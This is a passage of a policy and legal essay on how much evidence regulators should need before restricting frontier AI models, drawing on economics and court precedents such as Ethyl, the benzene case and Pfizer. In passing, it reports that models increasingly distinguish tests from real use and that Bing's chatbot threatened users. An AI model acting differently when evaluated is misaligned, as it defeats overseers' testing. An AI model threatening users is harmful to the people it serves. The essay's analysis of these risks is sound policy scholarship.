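Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the standard of proof should depend on how people will behave once they know how much evidence it takes to punish them. Courts traditionally ask how likely it is that the defendant did something harmful. If weak evidence is enough for punishment, fewer people will commit harmful acts, but some will also give up harmless ones for fear of a mistaken penalty, which Kaplow calls chilling. The best standard balances deterrence against chilling, and the likelihood of harmful conduct it requires could be far above or below 50%.

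His approach implies that a stricter standard can even increase the number of mistaken findings. Raising the standard encourages more people to do harmless things that look suspicious, so more of the borderline cases may involve innocent people.

This analysis suits fines, such as those in California's SB 53. Kaplow treats licences separately because there a tribunal decides directly whether the conduct will happen. The truth about the particular case, and the harm and benefit on each side, therefore matter much more. For example, he says a driving examiner should demand different levels of assurance for an ordinary licence and for one to carry hazardous substances. Applied to blocking a model's release, Kaplow's approach is close to Kaplan's.

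He also points out that high stakes alone don't justify a stronger standard of proof. People often say that criminal trials need strong proof because so much is at stake, but wrongly acquitting a dangerous person is also worse when the stakes are high. If both errors become worse by the same factor, the standard stays the same. Likewise, if frontier models are ten times as valuable and ten times as dangerous as people thought, regulators should require the same standard of proof as before.

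Most real licensing also affects behaviour in advance, because companies decide what to develop partly by what they expect to be allowed to sell. A rule that blocked models on a 2% chance of disaster might lead developers to drop safe projects that would look risky, and C has to include that loss. It might also lead them to test less, since a company that chooses its own tests has a reason to skip the most revealing ones if a worrying result would get its model blocked.

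Kaplow's best argument for a high standard is that it makes it harder for a government to abuse its power by concentrating its resources on an opponent, in civil cases as well as criminal ones. The speculation about why the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic in June makes this a realistic worry. But a high standard would protect dangerous models as well as unpopular companies. Written findings and a quick hearing before a judge seem a better remedy, because they expose a weak or vindictive case without making a strong one harder to win.

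### Precaution can be dangerous too

In its mild form, the precautionary principle is the rule that scientific uncertainty alone is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts this version, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he attacks a stronger one, which would require action against any possible serious harm until someone proves it absent. He objects that the strong version forbids everything, including the precautions themselves. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and strict drug testing keeps harmful medicines off the market but also keeps useful ones from sick people.

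AI precautions can backfire in the same way. A ban on models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos would also stop defenders from using them to find software flaws before attackers do. A regulator therefore has to count the harm a measure might cause as well as its price.

The most common objection to expected-cost reasoning is that it lets tiny probabilities determine policy. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. If L is $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, the threshold for the $2 billion measure falls from 2% to 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Nobody can tell a one-in-25,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance when the capability has never been seen, so anyone with a sufficiently frightening story could justify almost any measure.

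Sunstein's point goes some way towards solving this. Suppose the measure itself adds a small chance d of an equally large loss, perhaps by pushing development towards a less careful company. The regulator should then act only when

p > C/(eL) + d/e.

If d is 0.1% and e is 0.5, the second term is 0.2% however large L becomes. For the $100 trillion loss, the threshold is then about 0.2%, roughly fifty times higher than before. A bigger imagined disaster therefore pushes the threshold to zero only if the regulator can show that the precaution is almost perfectly safe, and the evidence about d will usually be as poor as the evidence about p.

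Regulators should not ignore small probabilities altogether. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These rules are generally accepted as reasonable. Engineers can support such figures with failure rates for parts and long operating records, but there is no comparable evidence for a one-in-a-million claim about an unobserved AI capability.

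### When nobody can defend a probability

Some critics think this problem affects every estimate of catastrophic AI risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of such a risk is "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. Koessler and her co-authors want companies to use risk estimates, but they too call such estimates "highly unreliable".

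Kaplow warns against being too squeamish about using base rates. A doctor who ignored how common a disease was would treat patients badly, and a regulator deciding about future conduct needs base rates for the same reason. He is right about the principle, but a doctor can estimate base rates from records of earlier patients, and a regulator has no such records for a capability that hasn't been observed yet.

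A regulator can often decide without a precise estimate by working out the break-even point and judging which side of it the truth probably lies on. If the break-even point is 2%, the regulator should act when defensible estimates run from 5% to 30% and should not act when they run from 0.01% to 1%. The disagreement within each range doesn't affect the decision. The question stays open only when the range includes the break-even point, as 0.1% to 10% does.

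One way to settle an open question is to choose the option with the smaller worst-case regret, meaning the loss from choosing wrongly. In the $200 billion example, acting needlessly wastes $2 billion. Failing to act against a real danger forgoes $98 billion, which is the $100 billion the measure would have saved minus its cost. The rule therefore favours acting. But because it ignores probability, it would favour acting just as strongly against an extremely unlikely danger with the same costs and losses. It is useful only for dangers that have already passed some test of plausibility, such as having evidence for each step between the model and the harm.

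Koessler and colleagues propose a more practical answer. Regulators or companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed it, and base their decisions mainly on those capabilities. They want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Someone would still have to make an uncertain estimate of h, the chance that a capability leads to disaster, but it would be built into the rule in advance and the public could criticise it. In an individual case, the regulator would then have to prove only the capability. That seems much better than asking a judge to estimate the probability of a pandemic during an emergency hearing.

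### The value of waiting

Regulators can often wait for new test results before deciding, an option the analysis so far has left out. Suppose the danger addressed by the $2 billion measure has a 5% chance of being real, well above the 2% threshold. Acting now has an expected cost of $7 billion: $2 billion for the measure, plus 5% of the $100 billion in losses that it wouldn't prevent.

Suppose that a year of testing would settle the question, and that a real danger would have a 10% chance of striking during that year. Waiting then has an expected cost of about $5.6 billion, which is less than the cost of acting at once because there is a 95% chance that the regulator will never need to impose the measure. If a real danger instead had a 50% chance of striking during the year, waiting would cost about $7.6 billion and the regulator should act at once. The two options cost the same when that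 chance is just under 40%. The probability that a danger is real can therefore be well above the break-even level and still not justify acting today.

Regulators have less reason to wait for better evidence when waiting could close off options. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if one choice is irreversible and better information is on its way, the reversible choice has extra value. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, have been published. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for a short hold on publishing the weights than for a permanent ban.

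Laws can be hard to reverse too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that early policy choices can shape a technology for a long time. It also warns of potentially irreversible harms from AI without safeguards. An expiry date helps with the first problem, because the measure then lapses unless someone renews it.

### The evidence dilemma

The case for waiting assumes that good evidence will arrive before the harm does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, doubt that policymakers can count on this. Their report, which over 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they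 wait.

Several causes of this uncertainty won't go away with time alone. Developers keep much of what they know private, and tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do afterwards. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Evidence also goes out of date. The report draws on work published before December 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI had a model that met the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

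Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. They point out that after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer may find emails in which engineers raise safety worries. Companies therefore have a reason not to keep such records unless the law requires them.

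They also think the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings. Industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on a certain use, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list fifteen such rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In February 2025 they found that the United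 States had fully put only one in place, a government AI institute. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

In the waiting example, with a 5% chance of danger, the regulator's best choice without new information was to act now, at an expected cost of $7 billion. A conclusive test a year away lowered that to $5.6 billion, so rules that made the test happen would be worth up to about $1.4 billion. Mandatory reporting costs far less, so regulators don't need much proof of danger to justify it.

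Casper and his co-authors are too confident that process rules will produce real evidence. They say that wrongly covering a company just creates some extra paperwork, which is roughly true of registration. But paperwork may also be all that the public gets, as with the bare-bones framework that xAI published under SB 53. Such a rule is worth having only if someone outside the company can check what the company reports.

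### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also want more evidence, but they oppose restrictions much more strongly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because companies have to build products and people have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much productivity out of electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments have time to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and to rely on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that if AI turns out to be normal, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make matters much worse.

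Resilience measures do very well in the break-even formula. Fixing the software that runs hospitals, for example, is useful even if no AI ever attacks one. If the ordinary benefits cover the whole cost, C is zero or less and the measure is worth taking at any probability of an AI disaster, so regulators don't have to settle on a forecast first.

Their case against restrictions is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. They could be right about the median even if the chance of a catastrophe were 5%, which is enough to justify the $2 billion measure in the example. Slow adoption also offers less protection against misuse than against accidents. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new AI system, but a criminal can try one the day it comes out and doesn't need it to be reliable.

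The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* counts an intervention as extraordinary if it tends to restrict people because of anticipated harms, to limit the liberty of those not directly responsible, and to bypass normal government processes. The last description fits the June order against Fable 5 very well, and the complaint about bypassing normal processes is fair. But a legislature could avoid this problem by writing a power to act on anticipated harm into an ordinary statute, with requirements for reasons, deadlines and appeals.

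The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. That reluctance is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on resilience. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, points out that building the capacity to govern very powerful AI will take years, and concludes that governments must start before the capabilities arrive. This argument is persuasive, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it. They would still disagree with Casper and his co-authors about what to do if a dangerous model arrives before the defences are ready. In that case, the value of e matters most. If hospitals could fix their software within three months, delaying a hacking model by three months might prevent most of the damage. The same delay would do much less against a model that could help design a new pathogen if a vaccine were still years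 away.

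## How have courts judged agencies that acted before harm was seen?

Courts have often let governments act against a danger before anyone could show that it had hurt people. In American cases, much depends on the statute's wording. A law against things that "endanger" the public lets an agency act on a significant risk, while a law about what is "likely" requires more. When agencies have lost, it has usually been because they skipped a required finding, leaned too far towards the worst case or ignored a milder measure, not simply because their science was uncertain. European courts reach similar results through the precautionary principle, though in merger cases they require the predicted harm to be more likely than not. The cases concern things like chemicals, nuclear waste and whales, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

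### Does the harm have to be probable?

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained fibres very similar to asbestos, and Duluth and other cities drew their drinking water from the lake. Workers who breathed large amounts of asbestos died of cancer far more often than other people. But nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres was harmful, or how many the people of Silver Bay were breathing. The federal government and three states sued, and the trial judge ordered the discharges to stop immediately, which in effect closed the plant.

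The most direct evidence about the water came from the bodies of Duluth residents who had drunk it for at least 15 years, whose tissues contained almost no fibres. Before the results came in, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, Irving Selikoff, had said that if the fibres weren't there in appreciable quantities, he would venture that there was no danger so far. Afterwards, the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to settle anything. The judges gave the result some weight but didn't treat it as conclusive. People argue the same way about AI evaluations. When a model fails a weapons exercise, worried observers can always say the exercise was badly run, so it would help if everyone agreed beforehand what a failure would mean.

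In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the federal appeals court for the 8th Circuit accepted that harm was not more likely than not, but still upheld an order to end the company's waste discharges because the evidence raised a "reasonable medical concern". It reversed an order for immediate closure, which would have put more than 3,000 people out of work to prevent a harm nobody could predict. The court gave the company time to move its waste onto land, but required it to start cutting its air pollution promptly because there was stronger evidence that breathing the fibres was harmful. Either side could ask for a new timetable if better science appeared.

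*Asbestos releases in Silver Bay, Minnesota* (Huch, 2024) reports that later studies failed to establish a serious threat from swallowing the fibres. So the part of the order about drinking water may have been a false positive, at least for health. It was an expensive one, since the company had offered to spend $243 million on cleaning up its air and water, but closing the plant at once would have been a much worse mistake.

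In *Reserve Mining*, the judges weighed the evidence themselves, with no agency decision to defer to. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would put a federal court in much the same position. But the 8th Circuit found in *Reserve Mining* that the danger was not imminent. Both the draft bill and the FRONTIER Act require an imminent risk, so a government with equivalent evidence about an AI model would lose under either one.

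The next big case was about a 1973 order from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that refiners reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but they disagreed about how much harm this lead did to people who also got lead from food and old paint. The EPA couldn't find an unexposed control group, because everyone breathed the air, and it couldn't ethically poison volunteers. It relied on several imperfect sources, including experiments in sealed chambers, comparisons of cities with suburbs and a Japanese study that nobody had finished analysing. A study of seven American cities went against the EPA's case.

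In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the agency's rule in December 1974. The two judges in the majority thought the "best (and only convincing) proof" of potential harm was what had happened in the past. No regulator could meet that test for an unobserved capability. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule in 1976 by five votes to four.

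The Clean Air Act covered fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additives, argued that this wording required harm to be at least probable. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can be enough. He read *Reserve Mining* as showing that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". This rule is very close to the break-even formula, p > C/(eL), in which doubling the loss L halves the probability needed. The judges left out the cost C, although they noted that the EPA had ordered a gradual reduction rather than a ban.

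In Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), the D.C. Circuit said it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from an expert agency working with uncertain science under a precautionary law. The EPA could draw on trends, preliminary data and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", as long as it explained its reasoning rationally and didn't act on "hunches or wild guesses". An AI regulator who extrapolated from a series of test scores to the next model would probably meet this standard, but one who had only a plausible story about a model taking over a country probably wouldn't.

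Ethyl also argued that lead from cars had to be dangerous on its own before the EPA could regulate it. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of someone who gets 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but 60 is a definite threat to health. AI developers make a similar argument when they say a model supplies only a small part of what a weapons team needs. By the court's reasoning, regulators should judge the danger by what the team could do with the model and everything else it already has.

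In the main dissent, Judge Malcolm Wilkey cited an EPA scientist's conclusion that lead in the air explained only 3% of the difference in blood lead between cities and suburbs. He also complained that many of the studies had reached the agency less than sixty days before it issued the rule, too late for anyone to criticise them. Later data supported the EPA on the science, since average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead. But Wilkey's complaint about late evidence was fair, and AI regulators will often face the same complaint because the most informative test results will usually be a few weeks old.

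The Clean Air Act set different tests for different powers. Before the EPA could list a pollutant for nationwide air quality standards, the Act required an actual "adverse effect" on health. The court thought this reasonable because a listing started a long and disruptive series of duties for the states. A legislature can therefore write a precautionary test for one power over AI and a stricter test for another, but it has to word them carefully.

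### A significant risk, more likely than not

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene clearly caused leukaemia at high concentrations, but there was hardly any direct evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million. OSHA instead relied on a general policy of assuming that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and setting the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet.

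The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene case. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find a "significant" risk at the existing limit. They said a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly wouldn't qualify, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. Three of the four added that the agency had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not". The fifth vote came from Justice William Rehnquist, who thought Congress had delegated too much power, so the passage on the burden of proof never had a majority. OSHA still tried to conform all its later regulations to the opinion, according to a casebook on H2O, an open library of legal teaching texts.

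The three justices' benzene test has the same form as the rule P(R ≥ t | evidence) > s, with s at 50% and t perhaps around one in a thousand. In the earlier example, the regulator who is 60% confident of a 1% risk could act under this test, but the one who is 10% confident of a 50% risk could not. The *Ethyl* court weighed probability and severity together, so both regulators might be able to act under its approach. A legislature that wants that result should use the word "endanger" in the statute.

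The benzene case allows more reliance on prediction than its reputation suggests. OSHA didn't have to wait for deaths or reach "anything approaching scientific certainty". It could use cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. It could also set a provisional limit, monitor workers exposed to lower levels, and tighten the limit if the monitoring showed it was too high.

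OSHA might even have won by arguing that the industry's own numbers showed a significant risk. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to about one death per 2,000 workers, half the risk that the justices said a reasonable person might find significant. OSHA instead rejected the estimate and said that nobody could calculate the benefits precisely. In 1987 it issued the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with a proper risk estimate. It calculated that exposure to the old limit throughout a career would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The 1987 limit is still in force.

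An agency regulating AI would repeat OSHA's mistake if it announced that no level of hacking ability is safe and left companies to prove otherwise. It would do better to publish a rough estimate of the risk and explain why a risk of that size matters.

A smaller dispute in the benzene case, about skin contact, is just as relevant to AI. OSHA had banned nearly all contact with liquid benzene, although an expert had testified that a simple test could show whether benzene passes through skin. The lower court held that OSHA had to get that information before acting. The U.S. Supreme Court left that question open and struck down the ban because OSHA hadn't found a significant risk. Still, if a regulator could have settled a question by testing a finished model for a week, it should expect a judge to ask why it didn't.

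### Cautious assumptions and worst cases

*Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023) limits how cautious an agency's assumptions can be. Fewer than 350 North Atlantic right whales were left, and some died after getting tangled in fishing rope. The Fisheries Service had to assess whether the lobster fishery was "likely to jeopardize" the species, but it often couldn't tell which fishery's rope had killed a whale. It resolved these doubts in the whales' favour by choosing pessimistic assumptions, which it thought Congress wanted because a 1979 committee report mentioned giving the species the "benefit of the doubt".

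The D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously for the lobstermen. The court held that "likely" in the statute meant more likely than not, and that a phrase in a committee report couldn't change that. The Service had to make its best prediction without skewing it toward either outcome. If it couldn't make a defensible prediction about an effect, it had to leave that effect out of its analysis.

The court was right about worst-case assumptions. Suppose an estimate depends on five uncertain quantities, and for each one the agency picks a value so bad that there is only a 10% chance of the truth being worse. If the five are independent, the chance that all five are that bad is one in 100,000, so calling the result likely is misleading. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often built this way, from guesses about the model's ability, who will get access to it, how many of those people are malicious, how well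 defences will work and how many people would die.

The instruction to leave out effects that nobody can predict is much harder to defend. Treating an unknown effect as zero is also an assumption, and it may be a bad one for a new and poorly measured capability. The court was applying a statute about what is likely, so the ruling doesn't extend to every law, but courts might apply it to an AI law that used the word "likely". A regulator could protect itself by publishing both a central estimate and a cautious one, and explaining which its statute calls for.

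### Ordering a test and ordering a ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA require testing of a chemical on weaker evidence than it needed to restrict one. Under section 4, the agency could make companies test a chemical that "may present an unreasonable risk". To restrict or ban a chemical under section 6, it needed a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical "presents or will present" such a risk, and it had to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection.

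Courts have read the word "may" as requiring less than proof that a risk is probable. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the industry challenged an order to test 2-ethylhexanoic acid, an industrial chemical, arguing that the EPA had to show that a risk was more probable than not. The D.C. Circuit required only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that the chemical was toxic enough, and human exposure high enough, to create an unreasonable risk. The agency could infer exposure from how factories made and used the chemical, without measuring it, and even a single exposure might be enough.

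The Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1988) notes that the companies had already submitted their test results by the time the court ruled. The court could still decide the case only because the rule also required exporters to file notices. Earlier that year, another appeals court had upheld a similar testing requirement for a group of fluorine compounds. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the EPA had a basis for concern but too little evidence about toxicity and exposure to justify regulating the compounds. This lack of evidence helped the EPA's case, because the purpose of the testing power was to obtain missing evidence.

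An AI law modelled on section 4 would let a regulator order tests for a dangerous capability on well-founded suspicion, which fits the earlier calculation of what a conclusive test is worth. The regulator would need a reason beyond pure speculation to suspect this kind of model, such as partial success on related tasks or a sharp improvement in its predecessors.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows how much harder section 6 was to satisfy. The agency began work on the rule in 1979 and finished it in 1989 (Nakayama 1992). The rule would have phased out almost every asbestos product. Although nobody seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer, the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

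The judges mainly faulted the EPA for comparing its ban with doing nothing and not working out what milder measures would achieve. The agency also hadn't properly studied the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free car brakes that might work less well. Banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would have cost $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives, fewer than the judges said would be lost to swallowed toothpicks in the United States over the same period.

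Under the same Act, the EPA won one case with little more than a well-founded suspicion and lost another despite overwhelming evidence of harm. An AI regulator that banned a model could lose in the same way, even after proving that the model can help design a weapon. If adding a filter to the model or limiting it to approved customers would remove most of the danger, the regulator would have to explain why it chose a ban.

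Some EPA staff and environmental groups concluded that having to do a cost-benefit analysis had made a ban impossible. Rothschild (2024) questions this explanation, but describes how it shaped Congress's 2016 amendments to the Act. The Democrats' top priority was to remove cost-benefit analysis from the decision on whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. In return, they let federal rules override more state controls on chemicals, which the industry had long wanted. If Rothschild is right, they gave up a lot to fix something that hadn't been the main problem. Congress may face a similar bargain over AI, since Anthropic's leaked draft also combined a new federal power with limits on the states. The EPA finally banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos American companies still imported, in 2024.

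### Deference also protects optimistic agencies

Courts that defer to an expert agency protect whatever it decides, including a decision that there is nothing to worry about. People who want strict AI regulation often hope for this deference, but it helps them only when the agency itself chooses to regulate strictly.

The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed underground, would never leak. The Commission admitted that this was uncertain because water might get into the repository, and it called the evidence for finding a suitable site "tentative but favorable". A lower court had struck down the assumption because it kept the uncertainty from affecting any decision to license a power plant.

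The justices reversed that ruling without dissent. The Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and balanced the assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. Most importantly, it was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential". More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for the waste from its nuclear power plants. The Commission was too optimistic about finding a site, but that doesn't show that sealed waste would leak.

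If a federal agency tested a model and announced that the model probably couldn't help design a new pathogen, courts would apply the same doctrine to any challenge. Critics could win by showing that the agency had hidden a bad result or ignored an obvious problem, but they would probably lose if their experts merely interpreted the same tests differently.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened this kind of deference. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed, telling judges to give agencies substantial deference on how much detail an environmental review needs and how far down a chain of consequences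 it should go. The decision is about environmental reviews, so it doesn't directly govern an order to block an AI model. But it rests on the general idea that agencies are better placed than judges to make predictive judgements.

### What courts still defer to

For forty years, courts also deferred to agencies on what ambiguous statutes mean, under the 1984 decision *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's view persuasive. The Court said that judges still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. Congress can still give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or by using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

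In *Ethyl*, the judges said that the EPA's reading of "will endanger" deserved "great deference", which a court could no longer say. But they also thought the reading was correct, and in 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to adopt a similarly precautionary approach. The part of *Ethyl* that lets an agency draw conclusions from incomplete evidence doesn't depend on *Chevron*.

Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law and the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model because it might cause a disaster in two years. A judge would decide independently whether a risk two years away can be "imminent". If the judge decided it cannot, the Secretary would lose, however good the evidence. Otherwise, the judge would probably defer to the Secretary's view that this model posed such a risk. Congress could give the Secretary more discretion by letting the department define "imminent" within stated limits.

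The Supreme Court has recently been strict about the government's legal authority in other settings too. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports does not let him impose tariffs. A government that stretched an old emergency statute to cover AI models might lose for a similar reason, before the court considered the evidence of danger.

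Courts' deference to agencies has limits, even on policy. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan for 23 states because the EPA had probably failed to explain whether the plan still made sense if some of the states dropped out. Similarly, if an AI agency's order covers one company while three others can release equally capable models, the agency should expect to have to explain what the order will achieve. Judges would also defer less if they came to treat the release of a model as speech, since they are much more demanding about predictions of harm when the government restricts speech.

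### Precaution in European law

The European Union's treaties require its environmental policy to rest on the precautionary principle, and EU courts have extended the principle to public health and safety. The courts read it as allowing regulators to act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but regulators still need evidence.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (Case T-13/99, 2002) is the classic case on how much evidence regulators need before they act. Farmers fed their animals small doses of an antibiotic called virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, which would make related human medicines useless. Nobody had proved this was happening, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition didn't think the evidence justified a ban. The EU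 banned the antibiotic anyway, and Pfizer, which made it, sued.

The court upheld the ban. It said a government can't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk founded on "mere conjecture", but can act on a risk that the available science adequately supports, even if nobody has conclusively demonstrated it. The judges separated the political decision about how much risk is acceptable from the scientific assessment of the risk. Politicians could disagree with their scientific committee, provided they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The EU had such reasons, including research on how resistance spreads between bacteria.

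*Pfizer* is probably the best guide to how EU judges would treat an order against a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It is also consistent with the AI Act's test of "serious and substantiated concern". A capability with some experimental support, such as models completing several of the steps involved, would probably pass. The ability to seize control of a country might not, because much of the argument that models could have it is still theoretical.

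European agencies can also lose the way the EPA did over asbestos. In *BASF Agro v Commission* (Case T-584/13, 2018), the EU's General Court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide that may harm bees, because the Commission had not assessed what the restrictions would cost or what would happen if it did nothing. Under the precautionary principle, the Commission could act despite gaps in the science, but it still had to consider the consequences of acting.

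Merger law treats prediction differently. When the Commission blocks a merger, it also acts on harm that hasn't happened, usually higher prices. In 2016 it stopped the owner of Three, a British mobile phone network, from buying its rival O2. The General Court annulled that decision in 2020, partly because it thought the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of harm to competition. In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (Case C-376/20 P, 2023), the EU's highest court rejected this standard as too strict and held that the Commission only has to show that significant harm is more likely than not. The same standard applies to allowing a merger, and it doesn't rise when the theory of harm is complicated.

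*CK Telecoms* would help an AI regulator against a developer who claimed that speculative theories need extra proof. But a long chain of events is hard to prove by a preponderance of the evidence. If harm depends on four independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance of all four is only about 41%. That is below the 50% threshold, so a merger authority would have to allow the deal. An agency applying the *Pfizer* test could act. The difference seems justified, because needlessly blocking a phone merger may do about as much harm as missing a problem with it, whereas a missed pathogen could do vastly more harm than a delayed product.

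### Minority opinion at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had to decide whether a government may act on the opinion of a few scientists when most disagree. The EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones because it feared that the residues might cause cancer, and the United States and Canada complained to the WTO. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires such a ban to be based on a scientific assessment of the risk.

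In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a risk assessment doesn't have to follow the majority scientific view. A responsible government may rely in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially when the risk is life-threatening. The risk doesn't have to reach a numerical minimum either. But theoretical uncertainty alone isn't enough to justify a restriction, because science can never prove that a substance will always be safe.

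The EU still lost because its studies showed that these hormones can cause cancer in general but didn't examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One scientist, George Lucier, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that perhaps one of those cases would come from eating treated meat. The Appellate Body found his estimate inadequate because he hadn't based it on studies of the residues themselves, not because he was in a minority or because the risk was small.

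That distinction would be useful in AI disputes, where respected researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. If a minority of researchers had tested a particular family of models and concluded that it would soon be able to run a cyberattack alone, their view could support a restriction. An eminent scientist's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction from AI would be much weaker support for the same restriction, because it gives little information about which model is dangerous or why.

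The food safety agreement doesn't cover AI, and the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019, so its rulings are useful here mainly as examples of careful reasoning. When the science is too thin for a proper assessment, a provision of the agreement lets a government adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but the government must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU hadn't relied on that provision in 1998, because it said its ban was permanent.

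## When does the law demand clear and convincing evidence?

American courts demand clear and convincing evidence mainly when the government wants to take something more personal than money, such as someone's liberty, citizenship or child. Stopping a company from selling an AI model takes nothing of that kind, so a court would probably accept a preponderance of the evidence unless the legislature had written a higher standard into the law. Free speech is the main complication, because judges will examine the government's predictions more closely if releasing a model counts as protected expression. Courts haven't settled whether it does.

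### What triggers the higher standard

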